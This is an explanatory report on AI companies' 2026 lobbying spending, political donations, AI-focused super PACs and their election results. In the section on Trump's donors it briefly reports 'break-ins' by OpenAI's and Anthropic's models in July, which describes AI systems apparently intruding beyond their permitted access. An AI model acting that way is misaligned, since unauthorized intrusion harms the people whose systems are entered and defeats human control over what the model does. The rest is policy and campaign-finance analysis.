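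The rest of the filings show that much of this lobbying concerned each company's own business. In the first quarter, Anthropic lobbied on "acceptable use policy", military procurement and supply chain risk, all of which related to its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Microsoft lobbied on subjects including AI in education, software patents and tax. Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety bills, which matter more to social networks and video sites than to AI labs. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter, Anthropic lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments, as well as members of both chambers of Congress.

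Companies that wanted preemption spent several times as much as Anthropic, which had publicly supported some of the rules that other companies were fighting. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in both of the first two quarters. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

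### What the companies disclosed

The table gives the total each company reported. Most of the figures come from Axios' two articles on the first and second quarters and from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which used CNBC's figures. Gold (2026) reported Meta's third-quarter total in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. 24 Orë, an Albanian news site, gave a combined total for three companies in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026).

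| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million, Axios | $5.99 million, Axios | $5.9 million, Gold |
| Google | $2.9 million, Axios | $3.57 million, Axios | — |
| Microsoft | About $2.4 million, worked out from The Next Web | $2.69 million, Axios | — |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million, rounded to $1.6 million by Axios | $1.97 million, The Next Web | In the last row |
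| OpenAI | $1.02 million, rounded to $1 million by Axios | $1.2 million, Axios | In the last row |
| Nvidia | Close to its 2025 level, Axios | $1.25 million, The Next Web | In the last row |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together | — | $4.42 million, the sum of the rows above | Nearly $6 million, 24 Orë |

Two watchdog groups published higher figures for some of the same companies. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $5.3 million in the second quarter and Microsoft spent about $3 million. Its figures for Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia match the table even though all four pay outside firms, so Issue One evidently did not add those firms' fees. Its higher figures may include separate filings by subsidiaries, such as Alphabet's self-driving car company, Waymo.

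POGO reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies $6.1 million for the second quarter ($7.5 million ÷ 1.23), but the companies' own totals add up to only $4.42 million. Counting outside firms' fees twice would produce such a gap. Comparing POGO's $7.5 million with the $4.42 million in the table would show an increase of 70 percent instead of 23 percent. The 24 Orë figure gives an increase of roughly a third.

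Issue One also counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations. That sum must cover January through June, as stated in the text, and not April through June, as stated in the subheading, because $41.8 million over 181 days is about $231,000 a day, the average in the title. The total was 10 percent higher than in the first half of 2025. The trade associations accounted for little of it. In the second quarter, TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000. Spending by the Data Center Coalition, which Axios tracked separately, grew faster, from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 in the same quarter of 2026.

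Anthropic's growth in lobbying spending stands out most. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times that in the same quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026 it spent over $3.5 million, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. Meta spent about $13.1 million in the same six months, more than twice as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Meta's spending is not rising steadily, since its third-quarter total was only slightly above the $5.8 million it had reported a year earlier.

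The Next Web headline about the two laboratories and Nvidia is accurate only if the laboratories' spending is combined, since OpenAI alone spent $50,000 less than Nvidia in the second quarter. All three companies set records in the third quarter, according to 24 Orë, so Nvidia must have exceeded the $1.9 million that it spent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Nvidia therefore spent at least $650,000 more than in the second quarter, which is a large part of the three companies' combined increase of about $1.5 million.

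Some of Anthropic's spending followed government action against the company, so these increases don't necessarily mean that companies are buying more influence. Anthropic's first record quarter came during the Pentagon dispute, and its second included the June export controls. A company whose products the government has just forced off the market will hire lobbyists even if it expects only to limit the damage.

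## Political donations, super PACs and the dispute over influence

In *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups*, a May 2026 Reuters story that she also shared, Rozen (2026) reported that the companies had sponsored lessons on using technology in moderation while designing apps that children found hard to put down. The story concerns social media, but public records on AI money would also leave out this way of buying goodwill. Sponsoring a children's charity is neither lobbying nor a campaign donation, so it need not appear in lobbying disclosure reports or FEC records.

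Google and Meta both sponsored the Girl Scouts, and Google also sponsored *Sesame Street* and *Highlights*, a magazine for children aged six to 12, according to the copy of the story on KSL, a Utah news site. Neither company would say what it paid, though Rozen reported that *Highlights* received at least $5 million from Google. Internal documents from lawsuits gave some idea of the motive. In a 2018 draft, Facebook researchers suggested allying with a third party that could "vouch for" the company's approach to claims about addiction. Meta told Reuters it did not act on the idea. Sesame Workshop, which produces *Sesame Street*, said Google had no control over its materials. Some researchers found parts of the lessons useful, such as the warnings about scams.

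Sponsorships like these can affect policy when the groups speak up for their sponsors. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* named the National PTA, a parents' organization, among the groups that took Meta's money and defended its initiatives for children. The PTA has since given up the sponsorship, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Google fund the kids groups they cite back at regulators*.

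### The August story about Trump's donors

In an August 6 Reuters report on political donations, Rozen and Alexandra Alper wrote that Democrats and some of President Trump's conservative supporters blamed his ties to the tech industry for his limited response to the July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The White House had said it was monitoring the OpenAI incident, and Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI.

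Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the relationship between AI companies and government staff "too cozy". He described himself as an opponent of the administrative state but wanted at least a basic regulatory framework. Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6 Capitol riot, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House". Among Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon said Trump had been "AWOL" because he thought the billionaire owners of AI companies were on his side. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that Trump "took millions from AI billionaires" and then set up a voluntary review that no one had seen.

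The story contains no reply from those the critics blamed. Anthropic declined to comment. The White House, OpenAI, the donors named in the story and the officials Trump had recruited from the industry did not respond.

Rozen and Alper reported that tech companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., the super PAC aligned with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $12 million after Trump's second inauguration. Elon Musk, Google investor Asha Jadeja and Stephen Schwarzman, chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, each gave at least $5 million in 2025.

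Musk may have given most of the $300 million. Rozen and Alper report that he spent more than $250 million to help Trump win in 2024, which is over 80 percent of the total if all of it counts toward that figure. His later $5 million, the Brockmans' $25 million, Andreessen Horowitz's $12 million and Jadeja's $5 million bring the sum to $297 million. This sum is approximate because the story gives several of the figures as minimums, but a handful of donors may have given nearly all the money.

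AI rules probably explain little of Musk's 2024 spending. He owns an AI company, xAI, but he also has large interests in cars and rockets, and he ran DOGE for the first months of Trump's second term. The $37 million from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz is a better measure of what people with a direct stake in AI rules gave to MAGA Inc.

### Whether the donations explain the policy

Rozen and Alper reported the link between money and policy as the critics' claim. They cited no document or official tying a particular gift to a particular decision, so the case for a link rests on timing and appointments.

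The timing looks suspicious. OpenAI asked for preemption in March 2025, the Brockmans gave their $25 million that year, and in December Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Trump also hired from the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became White House AI czar, Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios came from the AI company Scale AI. Sacks and Krishnan have since left, though Sacks still advises the White House from outside. The Campaign Legal Center, which favors tighter limits on political money, argued more broadly in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry's spending on Trump had produced clear "returns" in influence and that the industry then turned to Congress.

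But Sacks also argued for light regulation on the grounds that rules would slow American companies in their race with Chinese competitors. Someone who believes this would oppose strict rules without any donation, and donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, at the start of his term. Andreessen Horowitz gave its $12 million after the inauguration, so the money looks more like support for his policy than payment for it. The appointments are harder to dismiss as evidence of influence. Officials from the industry may sincerely hold views that suit it, but donations may still have helped determine who got those jobs. FEC records can't show whether they did.

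The Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, which shows that the industry could not get what it wanted from Congress. But the critics were talking about the White House, which kept pressing to block those laws after the vote, so the vote is weaker evidence against them than it first appears.

The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 are better evidence against the idea that donors had bought a hands-off policy. By mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

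None of the big MAGA Inc. donors in the Reuters story worked at Anthropic, but the company's treatment alone does not settle the dispute over influence. Anthropic had also fallen out with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI is a better test because its president was one of the largest donors, yet the government delayed its latest model too, as Axios reported. Officials did treat OpenAI more leniently, asking it to limit a release while forcing Anthropic to withdraw models already in use. That difference could reflect favoritism, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon explains it equally well.

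A narrower version of the critics' argument still holds. If officials decide case by case who may use a model, and publish no criteria, good relations with the White House are more valuable to a company than under fixed rules. AI executives then have a reason to donate even if no donation has yet changed a decision.

### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Some of the same donors are paying to influence Congress. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*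 (2026).

The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who "fought back against MAGA". Another AI super PAC ad called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".

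Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The nonprofit said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It wants AI companies to be more transparent and supports export controls on chips. It also opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

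The two groups are closer on preemption than their competing ads suggest. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants a consistent national framework and does not oppose state laws. He said lawmakers should act urgently because the technology is still young and people are adopting it quickly. Carson said preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach". They disagree mainly over how strict federal rules would have to be to replace state laws.

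Anthropic (2026) argued in a July statement that transparency alone is no longer enough because models are improving so fast. It wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine violators and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Critics argue that the company wants to use regulation to hinder its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. Anthropic says its concern about safety is sincere. Both could be true, since a rule can protect the public and still cost a small developer more than a large one.

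### What Anthropic's money could pay for

On February 12, Rozen reported that Anthropic would spend $20 million "to back U.S. political candidates" who support regulating AI, through a donation to Public First Action. That description was wrong. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Anthropic's announcement had been vague on this point, and Bloomberg, The Washington Post and Transformer itself had made the same mistake. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

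Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July and said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election. Reuters reported that limit in *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*, which has no byline in its syndicated copy. Public First Action may still spend the money on issue ads, which can come close to campaigning. One of its ads said New Jersey "needs leaders like" Representative Josh Gottheimer and urged viewers to call him about AI safeguards, according to Transformer.

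The restricted money can also help with elections indirectly. A politically active nonprofit may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending. Under that reading, a group with $60 million that it may spend on anything can put just under $30 million into elections. If a donor then adds $20 million for public education only, total spending rises to $80 million and the limit rises to just under $40 million. The donor's money never pays for campaign ads, but the group may spend up to $10 million more on them from its other funds.

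Anthropic's employees can give to campaigns directly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, one of the group's super PACs, which may spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the company also formed AnthroPAC, which passes on voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee.

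It is less clear who pays for most of the election work. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, received $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC and nearly $10 million from the nonprofit itself, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. About three-quarters of that money came from the nonprofit, which does not publish its donors.

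The Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million of its spending through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke FEC disclosure rules.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest between the two sides was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had helped write New York's RAISE Act. In February, Public First Action's Democratic super PAC spent $450,000 to support him, after Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that the two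 networks ultimately spent $21.3 million on Bores, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they put into all the primaries.

Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had pressed lawmakers to weaken, but spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Stan puts the money supporting Bores at about $15 million from Public First, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts it at $19 million from all the super PACs that favored AI safety rules.

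Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote, even though the side backing Bores spent about twice as much as the side opposing him. Money from outside the AI industry also played a part. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Lasher, who was already the favorite. Leading the Future gained little on policy from the result, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and said on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI company.

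The spending may still have worked as a warning. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state who saw $8 million spent attacking Bores might decide against writing an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in any election result. The fight also drew attention to AI, which Bores considered a benefit.

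### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the tracker figures Stan cites. The table shows the larger AI sums in the competitive races that *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed as decided the day after the vote.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
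| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First's network for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost in November |
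| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 from Public First's network against Gabe Evans, Republican; $977,000 from another super PAC for Manny Rutinel, Democrat, in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First's network for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's side paid for the South Carolina campaign, which Stan puts at $4.8 million. Democrat Annie Andrews, who won, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Public First's network did somewhat better in these races, although it also backed a losing candidate in Alabama.

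White found that crypto and AI super PACs had together put $74.7 million into losing sides in competitive races and $28.3 million into winning ones. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money on one Senate race in Ohio, so the combined figures make the AI industry's results that night look worse than the AI money alone would.

The results are also weak evidence of whether the AI money changed any votes. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that voter anger over data centers helped shape key races. Most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans in a bad year for their party, and they might have lost by as much without the super PACs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

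Earlier win rates were also a poor measure of influence, because many super PACs give small amounts to near-certain winners. White describes this as a way to buy or reward loyalty and improve the PACs' records. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC. The group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards.

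Spending on a race for a safe seat can't change who wins, so it must be meant to influence what the winner does in office. Critics worry about the precedent set by the crypto industry. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a fixed value. The comparable test for Leading the Future will be how the members it supported vote on preemption in the Congress that meets in January 2027.
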